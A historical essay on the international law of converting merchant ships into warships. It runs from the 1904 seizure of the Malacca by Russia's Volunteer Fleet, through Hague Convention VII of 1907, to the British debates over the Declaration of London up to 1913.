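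The formal examination was limited. The British consul at Algiers certified that the military stores belonged to his government, but gave only a general assurance about the rest of the cargo, based on a reading of the ship's manifest at the Foreign Office in London. Thomas Gibson Bowles, whose questions Balfour was answering, pointed out that the Russian *Official Messenger* gave a different account, in which the captors had opened the cargo and examined part of it with British agreement. He worried that people would say Britain had admitted the right of capture by admitting the right of examination. Balfour denied this. No prize court heard the case, so none ruled on whether the ship was carrying munitions for Japan.

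P&O claimed £25,000 from Russia. It waited three years for an offer of £6,117, refused that and a second offer of £7,348, and accepted £10,000 in 1908. The officers and crew whom the Russians had carried off got nothing from Russia. The cruise had worked rather well as commerce raiding, because it drove cargo away from P&O. P&O Heritage also reprints the directors' complaint that they had declined all cargo for Japan for a time, in case Russia treated it as contraband, and that merchants, particularly at Antwerp, had thought French and German ships safer.

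Lansdowne nevertheless thought the sinking of the British steamer *Knight Commander* "infinitely the most serious" case. Warships of Russia's Vladivostok squadron had stopped the steamer, taken off its crew after a perfunctory examination and sunk it with two shells. Nobody questioned the warships' status, so even perfect rules on conversion would not have prevented the sinking. As in 1870, regular warships had done something worse than the volunteers had.

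### The Comedian and the recall

Lansdowne had assured the Lords that Russia was ordering the Volunteer ships to make no more captures and would treat as void any they made before the orders arrived. The orders took about six weeks to reach the ships.

At six in the morning on 21 August, a Volunteer Fleet steamer stopped the British ship *Comedian* ten miles off the coast of South Africa. The *Comedian* was carrying general cargo from Glasgow and Liverpool to Durban. The Russians examined its papers for an hour and a half and let it go. According to the report from Natal, included in the telegrams of the colonial secretary, Alfred Lyttelton (1904), it was not quite dawn and the *Comedian*'s captain could not make out the cruiser's name. But he knew the *Smolensk* well and said it was that ship or one of similar build. It was almost certainly the *Smolensk*, which had been cruising off the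 Cape for a month, and the captain of the *Peterburg* later said that only one steamer had been searched.

The ships were still at work, although they may have been close to a telegraph office at about the time Russia was promising to recall them. *The Latest*, a cable dated 28 July, reported that both were leaving Suez because a Japanese cruiser was approaching. Once they were off the African coast, Russia had trouble reaching them and asked the British for help. On 25 August Lyttelton sent the governor of the Cape a most urgent telegram. Officials at any port where either ship might call were to hand over a message in cypher from the Russian government, made up of forty-four groups of five figures.

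In the end a British cruiser, HMS *Forte*, delivered the orders. The Auckland Star's *The Volunteer Cruisers* (1904) describes the meeting in early September, in a bay south of Zanzibar. The Russians weighed anchor when the *Forte* approached, then anchored again when the British captain signalled that he had important despatches. His boat carried over the tsar's message and a British demand that the searches stop. Captain Skalsky of the *Peterburg* came aboard to a guard of honour and announced that he was leaving at once. The ships exchanged twenty-one-gun salutes.

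The *Smolensk* had only 300 tons of coal left, and a German collier was on its way to meet it. The plan for the cruise also seems to have allowed sixty days from the arrival at Suez, and that time was just running out, so the recall may have made little difference to Russia.

### A naval commission after the event

On 25 October, three months after the *Peterburg* seized the *Malacca*, Russia renamed the *Peterburg* the *Dnepr* and the *Smolensk* the *Rion*, and formally transferred both ships to the navy. The New Zealand Herald's *Volunteer Cruisers Again* (1904) swapped the new names, but reported correctly that the ships "have been commissioned as cruisers".

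Russia had already converted other ships in the usual way. Navypedia lists the liners *Moskva* and *Kherson*, both renamed, as commissioned in August and September 1903, before the war. Three former German liners were commissioned on 26 July 1904, the day before the *Malacca* reached Algiers. If the *Peterburg* had become a warship in the Red Sea, as Russia claimed in July, it is hard to see why it needed a commission in October.

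This relabelling could not make the July seizures lawful if they had been unlawful at the time, but it made later ones harder to challenge. Balfour had told the Commons that the two ships "belonging to the Volunteer Fleet" would no longer act as cruisers, but after October they belonged to the navy. The *Rion* went back to sea in November and captured a German and a British steamer in 1905, after which the navy returned it to the Volunteer Fleet as the *Smolensk*. Russia may simply have been correcting a mistake, but the transfer also released it from its promise, if the promise is read literally.

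The place of this second conversion is also uncertain, because some accounts date the *Smolensk*'s return to Libau to 13 October and others to 13 November. If the later date is right, Russia commissioned the ship before it reached a Russian port.

British colonial officials had struggled with the same uncertainty all summer. In May Lyttelton had told Natal that the rules on "belligerent ships" covered only national vessels and that he did not need reports on merchant ships. On 14 July, the day after the capture of the *Malacca*, he ordered Ceylon, Hong Kong and the Straits Settlements, the colony that included Singapore, to refuse coal to any steamer of the Volunteer Fleet. Sir John Anderson, governor of the Straits Settlements, then asked whether such a ship could enter his port as a merchant ship, load weapons and claim to be a commissioned vessel as soon as it left colonial waters. He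 had no way to check its cargo, and thought it would be his duty to search the ship unless someone could assure him that it would remain a merchant ship until it reached a Russian port.

Lyttelton replied on 27 August that the government would not recognise such a claim. This went further than the public protest, since a ship that converted off Singapore might never have passed the Dardanelles. He added that Russia had now assured the Turkish government that Volunteer ships would not change their flag or act as belligerents until the end of the voyage. Because doubts might remain, each captain would have to sign a declaration of his destination and the ship's employment for the whole voyage before he could take on coal or cargo.

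Both the assurance and the declaration left Russia free to turn merchant ships into warships, and Britain did not ask it to give up the practice. The diplomats and governors were trying to settle when and where a merchant ship became a warship. A harbour master had to know whether he was selling coal to a merchant ship or a cruiser, and the captain of a neutral liner had to know whether the steamer signalling him to stop had the right to do so.

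## The 1907 Hague Convention, article by article

Forty-four states met at The Hague from June to October 1907 for the Second Peace Conference. The seizure of the *Malacca* was the immediate reason the programme included the conversion of merchant ships. The Fourth Committee took up the subject under the Russian jurist Martens, whose government had consulted him before releasing the *Malacca*. He asked the delegates whether belligerents could lawfully convert merchant ships into warships and, if so, on what conditions.

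Nobody disputed the right to convert merchant ships into warships, since the main naval powers had been preparing liners for war for decades. The committee also agreed, with little debate, on six conditions for a converted ship, which became Articles 1 to 6 of Hague Convention VII. It could not agree on what a warship is, where a merchant ship may become one, or how long the change must last.

Britain had hoped for more, and had instructed its delegates to seek a definition of a warship that would "prove sufficient to prevent the issue by any Power of letters of marque". Lord Reay, a former president of the Institute of International Law, proposed two classes, fighting ships and auxiliaries. According to *Peace Conference*, a Press Association cable sent from The Hague in early July, the auxiliaries would include merchant ships carrying sailors, troops, ammunition, supplies or despatches.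 Other delegates objected that this would bring in the law on neutral ships serving a belligerent, which was not on the programme, and Reay withdrew the proposal.

Reay then offered a definition that covered only fighting ships. Such a ship had to fly a recognised flag, its officers and crew needed their government's authority to attack the enemy, and the state had to have paid for its armament. The committee did not adopt this definition either. The final text does not define a warship or require the state to pay for its armament.

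### What a ship lost by failing the test

Article 1 of the convention denied a converted merchant ship the "rights and duties" of a warship unless the state had taken charge of it. The quotation is from the official American translation, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's 1915 pamphlet *The Hague Convention (VII) of 1907*. The convention did not forbid a state to arm a merchant ship and send it to sea, but a ship that failed this test remained a merchant ship, however many guns it carried. It had no right to stop and search a neutral steamer, and any capture it made was void.

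Article 1 was more practical than the 1856 rule, which carried no penalty. A government that wanted its captures upheld had a reason to meet the article's conditions. A neutral government could apply the rule without waiting for a tribunal, by refusing to treat a ship that did not meet the conditions as a warship.

The convention does not say what happens to the crew of a ship that failed to meet its conditions. Their status followed from the ship's, so they had used force at sea without belonging to a belligerent's forces, and an enemy who caught them could argue that they were not entitled to be treated as prisoners of war. On the harshest view they were pirates, which is how Spain had threatened to treat the officers of certain ships in 1898. The penalty fell mainly on the sailors, who had less say in their ship's legal status than the government that sent them out.

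A ship could benefit from losing a warship's duties, because neutral ports restricted supplies and repairs for visiting warships but did not place the same restrictions on merchant ships. A raider would do best with a warship's rights at sea and a merchant ship's freedom in port, and the delegates who worried about reconversion had this combination in mind.

The sanction also worked only if the raider needed its status as a warship. The captor's own prize court ruled first on whether a capture was valid, and a government that had sent out a ship of doubtful status could expect some sympathy from its own judges. A raider that sank its victims instead of sending them into port had even less to fear from a court.

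Only Article 1 spells out the loss of status. Articles 2 to 6 state what the ship, its commander, its crew or the belligerent "must" do, without stating the consequence of failing to do it. The preamble describes the rules as the "conditions" on which states may convert ships, so the natural reading is that a ship must meet all six. That reading makes sense for the flag and the commander's commission but is awkward for the laws of war, because a regular cruiser does not become a merchant ship when its captain commits an unlawful act.

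### The six conditions

Article 1 requires a converted ship to be under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flies. Private owners had organised and answered for the cruise of the *America*, but under Article 1 the navy decides where the ship goes and the state answers for the result. A letter of marque already gave the government some distant authority over a privateer. The words "direct" and "immediate" rule out giving the owner general permission and letting him run the voyage himself.

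Outsiders would have found this condition hard to check, because the master of a neutral ship could not tell who had given a cruiser its orders. A neutral government could demand compensation and see whether the belligerent accepted responsibility, as P&O's claim over the *Malacca* eventually obliged Russia to do, but by then the capture was long past.

Under Article 2 the ship must carry the external marks of its country's warships, chiefly the naval flag. Privateers had also sailed under their country's colours, but the new rule required a converted ship to look like part of the navy. This is the only condition that the master of a neutral steamer could check for himself when his ship was stopped. The article does not specify when the ship must put the marks up or whether it must keep them up for the whole voyage. The *Peterburg* would have met this condition, since it was flying the naval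 ensign when it stopped the *Malacca*.

Article 3 requires the commander to be in the state's service, to hold a commission from the competent authorities, and to appear by name on the list of officers of the fighting fleet. This excludes private captains such as John Kehew of the *America*, who sailed under a state licence but worked for private owners. It also lets outsiders check a commander's status, since a consul or a foreign ministry with a copy of the navy list could quickly look up his name.

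One delegation wanted to go further and require the commander to carry his commission and papers proving that the ship had been properly converted. The committee rejected this, which was strange if the aim was to reassure neutrals, because a boarding officer could have shown such papers to the master of the ship he was about to search. Without them, the proof of the commander's status was in a printed book that few merchant ships would have carried. The condition probably gave the better-prepared navies no trouble, since the captains of Russia's Volunteer Fleet already held commissions in peacetime.

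Article 4, a single sentence, requires the crew to be under military discipline. A privateer's crew had served under a private contract with the owners, whereas a sailor on a converted ship who disobeyed or plundered had to face naval law. The article does not require the crew to enlist in the navy, be citizens of the state, or have any training, and it does not mention pay. An outsider could hardly verify the condition except by reading the belligerent's statutes or questioning captured sailors, although uniforms might offer a clue.

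Only Article 3 and Article 5, which binds the ship to the laws and customs of war, provoked any discussion. The United States delegation thought Article 5 was an unfair slur on ships that its navy had bought and regularly commissioned in peacetime, since nobody thought ordinary cruisers needed such a reminder. Louis Renault, a Paris law professor and legal adviser to the French foreign ministry, replied that the article matched the first article of the Hague regulations on land warfare. Those regulations give volunteer corps the rights of an army if they meet certain conditions, including respect for the laws of war.

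Renault compared a converted liner to a volunteer corps that has to earn recognition, and the parallel explains the whole convention rather well. It does not fully answer the American objection. Privateers also had to obey the laws of war, so Article 5 removed nothing specific to them, and a breach would show only in the ship's conduct.

Article 6, the last condition, requires a belligerent that converts a merchant ship to announce the conversion in its list of warships "as soon as possible". Privateers did not belong on such a list. Neutral governments could therefore consult a document that Britain's colonial governors had lacked in 1904.

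The article's weakness is that it sets no deadline and does not require the belligerent to tell neutrals before the ship starts stopping them. A government could plausibly claim that listing a ship converted far from home would take weeks. The condition still has some force. If the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk* entered Russia's list of warships only when they were formally transferred to the navy, three months after their first captures, a government would have struggled to argue that this was "as soon as possible".

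The articles were easiest to check where a belligerent had least reason to cheat. A government could hoist a flag and print a name with almost no effort. The difference between a cruiser and a privateer depended much more on whether the navy really controlled the voyage and whether naval law really applied to the stokers, and outsiders could see little of either.

### Where a merchant ship could become a warship

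Reay's definition had also limited where a ship could change status. It could become a warship only before leaving a national port, and could lose that status only after returning to one. The Press Association cable described the British proposal in terms that newspaper readers of 1904 would have recognised: an auxiliary cruiser must not leave a belligerent's port under a merchant flag and turn into a warship at sea.

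Britain argued that a neutral state would break its own neutrality if it let a belligerent convert a ship in one of its harbours, and that a belligerent that converted a ship in neutral waters would violate its duties to the neutral. It opposed conversion on the high seas because warships had the right to search neutral vessels, so neutrals had a right to know which ships could search them. Reay argued that there would be "regrettable incidents" and endless disputes over the neutrality laws if any steamer could leave a neutral port as a merchant ship and suddenly reappear as a cruiser.

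The Dutch delegate supported limiting conversion to national ports. The American and Japanese delegates did too, provided that conversion was also allowed in ports and territorial waters under the converting state's military or naval occupation.

Germany, Russia and France opposed the restriction. They pointed out that no existing rule of international law prohibited conversion on the high seas. Many states had laws that allowed them to use their citizens' property in war. They argued that if such a state could exercise that power in its own territory, it could also do so on the open sea, which was under nobody's jurisdiction. They did not claim the same freedom everywhere, and Renault expressly agreed that conversion must not take place in neutral ports or territorial waters.

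A warship that took a suitable enemy vessel as a prize at sea could put an officer and some men aboard and use it as a warship at once. They also argued that if this was lawful, a cruiser that met a merchant ship of its own country could surely do the same.

The three powers had the better case under existing law, and Britain was asking for a new rule. The English jurist Mountague Bernard had written that a state could build, arm, commission and use a cruiser that had never entered one of its ports. He thought it an open question whether states should prohibit this, but they had not yet done so. Another English lawyer, Sir William Harcourt, thought it wise to discourage commissions on the high seas, but he was giving policy advice rather than stating the law.

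The argument from prizes was awkward for Britain, because British commanders had turned prizes into warships at sea. A neutral captain would have found such a ship as hard to identify as a converted liner. But the parallel does not answer the whole objection, because the captor of a prize has not used its merchant flag to pass through a canal or load coal in a neutral harbour. The *Peterburg* had passed through a canal under its merchant flag, and that was why its conversion looked like a trick.

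Geography probably influenced the delegates at least as much as law. Britain had harbours all over the world, and if "national port" included colonial ones, its liners could convert in most oceans without breaking its own rule. Britain also had the most merchant ships for others to raid. Germany and Russia had few ports overseas, so a rule confined to national ports would have kept them from converting any fast steamer that was abroad when war broke out. Geography explains France's position less well, since France had colonial ports of its own, but it also had a network of mail steamers that were meant to join the navy.

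Count Tornielli, who led the Italian delegation, proposed a compromise. A ship that left its country's waters after hostilities began could not change its character on the high seas or in another state's waters, but a ship that had sailed before the war could still convert at sea. His colleague Guido Fusinato defended the restriction, arguing that a ship abused a neutral port's hospitality if it was received there as a trader and gave up that character as soon as it reached the open sea.

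This was a sensible limit. It would have applied to the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, which left the Black Sea five months into the war with Japan, but not to a liner that was in mid-ocean when war broke out and whose owners had planned no deception. Britain accepted it, although this meant letting Germany convert the ships that a German admiral would most have wanted to convert at sea.

The vote was nine to seven.

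| For the Italian proposal | Against |
|---|---|
| Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United States | Argentina, Austria-Hungary, Chile, France, Germany, Russia, Serbia |

A majority of two votes could not bind the seven states that had lost, which included landlocked Serbia and three of the powers most likely to convert ships.

In the preamble, the states declare that they could not agree whether conversion may take place on the high seas. The question of place therefore "remains outside the scope of this Agreement and is in no way affected" by the articles that follow. The quotation is from the English version put before the British Parliament, *International Convention Relative to the Conversion of Merchant-Ships into War-Ships* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1910).

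The drafters may have left out more than they needed to. The preamble sets aside the whole question of where ships could be converted, not just whether they could be converted on the high seas, even though the delegates had come close to agreeing that conversion in neutral waters was wrong and France had said so outright. A neutral government that objected to a conversion in its own harbour would have had to rely on the general law of neutrality.

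Each government kept the position on high-seas conversion that it had brought to The Hague. If a German liner took on guns from a German cruiser in the middle of the Atlantic and met all six conditions, Germany could call it a warship and Britain could refuse to recognise it as one, because the convention neither prohibited nor authorised the conversion.

Turkey, whose Straits the Russian ships had used in 1904, tried to protect itself by signing with its own reservation. It did not undertake to recognise as warships any vessels that were in Turkish waters or on the high seas under a merchant flag and were converted when hostilities opened. This went further than the Italian compromise because it covered ships already at sea when war began. Turkey never ratified the convention, so the reservation served only as a public warning.

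The same conference drew up a convention for an International Prize Court, which would have heard appeals from the belligerents' own prize courts. Where neither a treaty nor a generally recognised rule existed, its judges were to apply "the general principles of justice and equity". Their decision in the first case about a ship converted at sea could have given states the rule that the diplomats had failed to write.

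Britain drew the opposite lesson. In February 1908 its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the other maritime powers that states were unlikely to accept the court while the law it would apply remained so vague. He invited them to London to agree on the rules first, but they failed to agree on conversion at sea there too. Elihu Root, who had been US secretary of state during the Hague conference, said in a 1912 speech that it had proved "quite impracticable" there to reach any conclusions of real importance on disputed questions of this kind (reprinted in Scott 1919, *The Declaration of London, February 26, 1909*). His assessment is fair on the place of conversion, but he undervalued the six conditions, which had at least made it harder to pass off a licensed private raider as a warship.

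### Changing back

The Japanese delegate argued, against the supporters of conversion at sea, that a ship able to become a warship in an hour could presumably stop being one just as quickly. If a merchant ship could lawfully hoist a naval flag on the high seas, it was hard to see why it could not also lawfully haul the flag down there.

Austria-Hungary proposed that a converted ship should keep its new status until the end of the war, and the Mexican delegate agreed. They wanted to prevent a converted liner from entering a neutral harbour as a warship, leaving when the port's rules required it to, and converting back at sea. It could then return to the same harbour a few hours later as a merchant ship, with no limit on what it could load.

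Austria-Hungary had voted with Germany against the Italian compromise, so it accepted that a ship might convert at sea and objected only to repeated conversion. Britain's draft addressed the same problem by allowing a ship to give up its warship status only in a national port. A liner could then go home, return to trade and sail again during the war, but it could not switch back and forth during one voyage.

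The Austrian rule would have been simpler for outsiders to apply. Once a ship had appeared on a list of warships, every harbour master could have treated it as one until the war ended, without having to find out where it had been since. The rule would also have been more expensive, because a navy that borrowed a fast liner for two months would have taken it out of ordinary trade for the whole war. That might have made owners less willing to offer their ships and governments slower to take them.

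The committee adopted neither version. Because it had failed to agree on the place of conversion, it decided to leave the duration open as well. That reasoning fits the British draft, which was entirely about the port where the ship changed back, but not the Austrian proposal, which would have worked equally well for a ship converted in Hamburg and one converted in the South Atlantic. In London a year later, the delegates nearly agreed on reconversion but again left it out because they had not resolved the larger question of where ships could be converted.

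lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907*, which reprints a note by the legal scholars Schindler and Toman, lists reconversion before the end of the war alongside the place of conversion as the matters that the signatories could not settle. The omission also weakened Article 6. A belligerent had to announce that a merchant ship had become a warship, but it had no duty to announce the change back. A neutral official who relied on the published list might treat an ordinary trader as a cruiser, or might have to take its captain's word that the list was out of date.

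### All the belligerents or none

Article 7 is a general participation clause, which means the convention applies only between states that are parties to it, and only if every belligerent is a party.

The second half of the clause is unusual. Under the Declaration of Paris, a party had no obligations towards an outsider, but its obligations towards other parties continued even if an outsider joined the war. Under Article 7, those obligations lapse. Suppose Britain and Germany are at war and both have ratified. Each can hold the other's converted ships to the six conditions. If a state that has not ratified then joins either side, even one with no navy, the convention ceases to apply between Britain and Germany too.

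Likewise, a neutral that had ratified the convention could rely on it only as long as all the belligerents had ratified it too, and a neutral outside the treaty could never rely on it.

The clause made the number of ratifications unusually important. Thirty-seven states signed the convention in October 1907, but only twenty-three of them ever ratified it, by a count of the current list in the official register, which the Netherlands keeps (Treaty Database, *Convention relative to the conversion of merchant ships into war-ships*).

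| Step | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in 1907 | 37 | |
| Signed and later ratified | 23 | Britain, Germany, Russia, France, Japan, Spain |
| Signed but never ratified | 14 | Italy, Greece, Turkey, Argentina, Chile |
| Joined later without signing | 6 | Nicaragua, Liberia, China, Finland, Ethiopia, Poland |
| Took over an earlier state's obligations | 10 | India, Pakistan, South Africa, Ukraine |

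The list omits Serbia and Montenegro, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's pamphlet includes among the states that had signed without ratifying. The pamphlet draws on official tables as they stood at the end of 1914. Including these two brings the total to thirty-nine signatures. Five states at the conference did not sign: the United States, China, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Uruguay. lagen.nu gives a total of seventy-five parties, which is incompatible with the Dutch register.

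Britain, Germany and Russia all ratified the convention on 27 November 1909, and it came into force between the first group of parties sixty days later. Their quarrel over conversion at sea evidently did not stop them from accepting the rest of the convention. Italy, whose delegates had tried hardest to find a compromise on where ships could be converted, never ratified.

The United States was the most important country that did not sign the convention. It had voted with Britain on the place of conversion, but it had never joined the Declaration of Paris, on which the convention built. Spain, which had also not joined the Declaration by 1898, signed the convention in 1907 and ratified it in 1913.

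James Brown Scott, who directed the Carnegie Endowment's legal work, published the pamphlet to help readers work out which treaties bound the states then at war. He reminded them that a signature alone showed an intention to ratify but created no legal obligation. Serbia, a belligerent from the first day of the war in 1914, had not ratified Convention VII. Neither had Montenegro, which soon entered the war. Montenegro's delegates at The Hague had all been Russian officials, including Martens, and Russia itself had ratified on the first possible day. Read literally, Article 7 therefore kept the convention from applying at any point in the First World War.

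The effect of this was limited, because most of the six conditions wrote down principles that states had already accepted and that still held when the treaty did not apply. The ban on privateering also continued to bind the parties to the Declaration of Paris in their dealings with one another. A government could still appeal to general practice on the flag, the commission or naval discipline. That would have been harder for the duty to publish each conversion, which looks more like an invention of the 1907 delegates. A party could also leave the convention by giving one year's notice.

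### The Prussian volunteers and the *St. Louis* under the six conditions

The rules came after the schemes that had caused the earlier arguments, but applying them to those schemes gives a fair idea of how strict they were. The Prussian volunteer navy of 1870 is the obvious test, because France had called it privateering. The American liner *St. Louis* of 1898 is the hardest case among the ships that served, because it seems to have kept its company crew on civilian terms.

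| Article | Prussian volunteer ships, 1870 | *St. Louis*, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State authority, control and responsibility | Met on paper | Probably met |
| 2. Marks of a warship | Met | Probably met |
| 3. Commissioned commander on the officers' list | Commission met, listing uncertain | Met |
| 4. Crew under military discipline | Met | Doubtful |
| 5. Laws and customs of war | Never tested | No known breach |
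| 6. Entry in the list of warships | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The Prussian scheme's terms on the men, the officers and the flag already met most of the requirements of Articles 2 to 4. Prussia would also have had to print the names of the officers and ships, which any navy office could have done in a few days.

Only Article 1 leaves much room for argument, because of the owner's part in supplying the ship and finding its crew. But the decree put the men into the navy, and Article 1 concerns who commands the ship, not who recruited the sailors. A critic could still have questioned whether the owner would stay out of decisions at sea, but France's complaint would probably have failed in 1907, just as it had failed with the British law officers in 1870.

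The *St. Louis* meets the conditions about command more easily, since its naval captain, Goodrich, took his orders from the navy. Article 4 is the likely obstacle, because the ship would have failed it if the crew remained ordinary employees of the International Navigation Company and were not subject to naval law.

Article 4 requires the crew to be under discipline, but not to be enlisted. A government could comply by extending naval law to everyone on board for the length of the war. Goodrich would have kept the civilian crew he was so proud of, but the rule would have changed what could happen to a man who refused an order, which is a real difference between a warship and a merchant ship.

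None of the articles addresses the features that had made these ships look like privateers to their critics. Under the Convention, Prussia could still have offered premiums for sinking enemy ships, the crew of the *St. Louis* could still have received prize money, and the ships in both cases could have remained private property. Reay's draft would have required the state to pay for the armament, but a government could still have hired a ship whose owner expected a share of its captures.

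To qualify as a warship under the 1907 convention, the *America* of 1813 would have needed a naval officer in command, a naval flag, a crew under naval law and an entry in the navy list. The six articles would not have stopped the government from letting the owners keep the ship and granting them half the proceeds. But Article 1 would have put the ship under the navy's immediate control. An admiral could then have sent it to watch an empty harbour for the rest of the war, and few investors would have paid to fit out a ship on those terms.

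## The argument over conversion at sea, 1908 to 1914

Ten naval powers met in London from December 1908 to February 1909 to agree on the law that the new International Prize Court would apply. Each government first wrote a memorandum stating what it believed the existing rules were. *The Declaration of London* (Scott, 1919) collects these memoranda with the British instructions and reports. The governments were no closer to agreement on conversion than they had been at The Hague.

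| Power | Conversion on the high seas | Changing back during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Lawful | Forbidden |
| Russia | Lawful, under the 1907 conditions | Not mentioned |
| France | Lawful | Not mentioned |
| Austria-Hungary | Acceptable under extra conditions | Better forbidden |
| Italy | Unlawful for ships that left home waters after war began | Not mentioned |
| Britain | Unlawful | Not mentioned |
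| Spain | Void | Not mentioned |
| Japan | Unlawful | Only in its own, allied or occupied ports and waters |
| Netherlands | Unlawful | Forbidden |
| United States | No statement | No statement |

France again argued that every state had full authority over its own ships on the open sea. Austria-Hungary replied, in effect, that the sea belonged to everyone and that other states' interests limited this authority. Spain argued that a ship sails on papers that one port issues for a voyage to another, and that those papers would be worthless if the state could change the ship's character on the way.

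Britain again argued from the position of the neutral captain, whose ship a prize court could condemn if he resisted a lawful search. This is a good argument for requiring a naval flag, but a weaker one for requiring conversion in a home port, because a liner that hoists the ensign in mid-Atlantic is as easy to recognise as one that hoisted it at Portsmouth. The advantage of a home port is that news of the conversion has time to spread before the ship sails.

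Austria-Hungary made the most practical suggestions. It wanted a minimum number of guns, a minimum speed, and compensation from any state that broke the rules. It also wanted immediate notice of where each conversion took place, which Article 6 of the 1907 convention did not require.

### The peacetime list

Sir Edward Grey did not expect the conference to agree on what the law already was. He told his delegates to seek a compromise that would bind the naval powers in future, and gave them two practical objections to conversion at sea. A merchant captain could seize ships without warning. A fast merchant ship far from home when war broke out could also move between neutral ports with a merchant ship's privileges until it reached the best place to become a raider.

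He proposed that each government publicly name, in advance, the merchant ships it considered suitable for conversion and enter them in its navy list. Only those ships could convert on the high seas, and neutral ports would treat them as warships even before they converted.

A German liner in a South American harbour when war broke out could have taken no more coal and stayed no longer than a cruiser if Germany had listed it. If Germany had not listed it, the liner could have loaded freely but could not have become a warship at sea. Either way, it would have lost the combination of free loading and conversion at sea that had made the *Peterburg* so irritating in 1904.

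The list would have been less help to a captain at sea. He could have checked whether an approaching steamer might be a warship, but he would have had to rely on its flag to know whether it had become one. The list would also have been expensive for shipowners, since a listed liner would have faced a cruiser's restrictions in every neutral port even if the navy never called for it. The enemy would also have learned from the list which ships to follow.

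The British delegates reported that they had offered to recognise conversion at sea in return for some safeguards. They wrote that the other side refused to "abate one jot" from its claim to an unrestricted right, which it regarded as existing law. Britain then declined to recognise the right at all. As a result, conversion was the only subject on the programme that the Declaration of London, signed on 26 February 1909, did not mention.

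The British had very little to bargain with. They were offering Germany, France and Russia recognition of a right those governments believed they already had, in exchange for limits they did not want. If the talks failed, the three governments would be as free to convert their liners as before. The delegates' account is probably a little unfair to Germany, whose memorandum had accepted that a converted ship must stay a warship until the end of the war. But Germany would not compromise on where ships could be converted, which mattered most to Britain.

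### The charge of legalising privateering

Opposition to the Declaration grew in Britain, and by 1911 nearly thirty chambers of commerce and ten shipping associations had reported against it. They worried mainly about food supplies and the sinking of neutral ships, but also about conversion. In a House of Lords debate on 8 March (Hansard, 1911), Lord Desborough quoted the 1856 ban on privateering and said that attempts were being made to revive the practice "in a worse form than has ever been experienced". He then read Grey's two objections and asked why the new code had left such a gap.

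Desborough argued that fast converted liners threatened British trade. Britain owned about half of the world's sea-carrying trade, but he believed it had no cruisers between Vancouver and Cape Horn that could defend it, and he thought the twenty-seven cruisers available elsewhere quite inadequate. He also counted seven of the ten powers as opponents of conversion at sea. That count was too high, because Austria-Hungary had been willing to allow it under conditions and the American memorandum had not mentioned it.

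In June, 102 admirals signed a memorial against ratification. The Spectator (1911) summarised a complaint by one of them, Lord Charles Beresford, that the Declaration legalised the sinking of neutral ships and did not forbid a revival of privateering. His wording was more careful and harder to answer than the popular charge that the Declaration would "legalise privateering". If converted liners could do a privateer's work, Britain had got little in return for its concessions to neutral traders in 1856.

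Lord Desart, who had led the British delegation in London, had already answered the popular version in a memorandum of December 1910, which the government put before the Imperial Conference of 1911. He wrote that the Declaration legalised nothing and only recorded that the powers disagreed, though its articles did not mention the disagreement. He admitted that conversion at sea could have serious consequences, some of them rather like those of privateering. But the 1907 convention gave a converted ship the character and obligations of a warship, which no treaty had done for privateers.

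Desart conceded that no generally recognised rule forbade conversion at sea, and that he could find no authority to refute the claim that a sovereign state might deal with its own ships as its own law allowed. He had found no case of Britain commissioning a British merchant ship on the high seas, but British officers had commissioned captured ships there. The delegates had therefore been asking for a new rule. Desart personally doubted that even British prize courts would deny the right to convert ships at sea.

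Desart's account is hard to reconcile with the British memorandum of 1908, which called conversion at sea "entirely novel" and found no precedents for it. The memorandum dismissed the cases about captured ships because they concerned only the rights of the original British owners. The courts had indeed decided only those rights, but the cases still showed that ships had become warships at sea without anyone treating the change as void. Desart's account was more honest, and he had no obvious motive to weaken a position he had defended in London.

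He concluded that the Declaration left Britain's position largely unchanged. Britain could still protest against a conversion when it was neutral, but the protest would carry little moral weight without a recognised rule behind it. If Britain was at war, it would have to meet force with force, which might mean building more cruisers to protect the trade routes. The only legal remedy he could suggest was for British representatives in neutral ports to report suspicious enemy liners, so that Britain could ask the neutral government to detain them before they sailed, although the enemy would be pressing for their release.

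Desart's reply to the charge of legalising privateering is convincing but limited. A liner under a naval officer, with a crew subject to naval discipline, did not become a privateer merely by changing its flag at sea. But the reply did not help shipowners who had expected the 1856 ban to make their cargoes safer.

Australia had particular reason to worry. Its representative at the Imperial Conference, Egerton Batchelor, said that nearly all the foreign mail steamers calling in Australia, especially the German ones, received large state subsidies and had crews from the naval reserve. Grey agreed that a rule on conversion was desirable but told him there was no way to get one into the Declaration.

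It was also uncertain how the proposed prize court would rule on conversion. Desart had accepted that it might either recognise or reject the right. In June the MP John Butcher asked, according to Hansard (1911), whether the court's judges could decide the legality of conversion by their own idea of justice and equity, and whether their decision would bind British subjects. The minister replied that the matter was too complicated to deal with in an answer to a parliamentary question.

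When the Commons debated the bill connected with ratification, Reginald McKenna, then First Lord of the Admiralty, took a firmer position than Desart. According to the Spectator, he said Britain would not be bound in any way to grant belligerent rights to merchant ships converted on the high seas. He was right, since Britain had never accepted the practice. But his statement left open what the navy should do with such a ship and its crew if it captured them. The Declaration never came into force and the prize court never sat, so no judge settled the question either.

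### Privateers, pirates or lawful combatants

The problem came before the Committee of Imperial Defence on 6 February 1913. The committee was a body of ministers, officials and senior officers that advised on defence. Its *Minutes of the 122nd Meeting, February 6, 1913* (1913), marked secret, list the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, in the chair and ten other members of his cabinet present. They discussed whether the state should guarantee British shipping against the risks of war. A committee under Austen Chamberlain had rejected such a scheme about five years earlier, but the Admiralty now argued that the dangers had grown.

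The Admiralty believed that many German merchant ships already carried guns and ammunition. If war broke out, the German government could alert them by wireless, and they could mount the guns at sea and attack British trade at once. British warships would eventually hunt them down, but some British merchant ships would be lost first.

Lord Crewe, the secretary for India, wanted to know whether these ships were legally privateers, whether Britain could treat them as pirates, or whether they were lawful combatants. He thought the answer might affect British policy. If they were lawful combatants, Britain could adopt the same practice and would have far more merchant ships to use.

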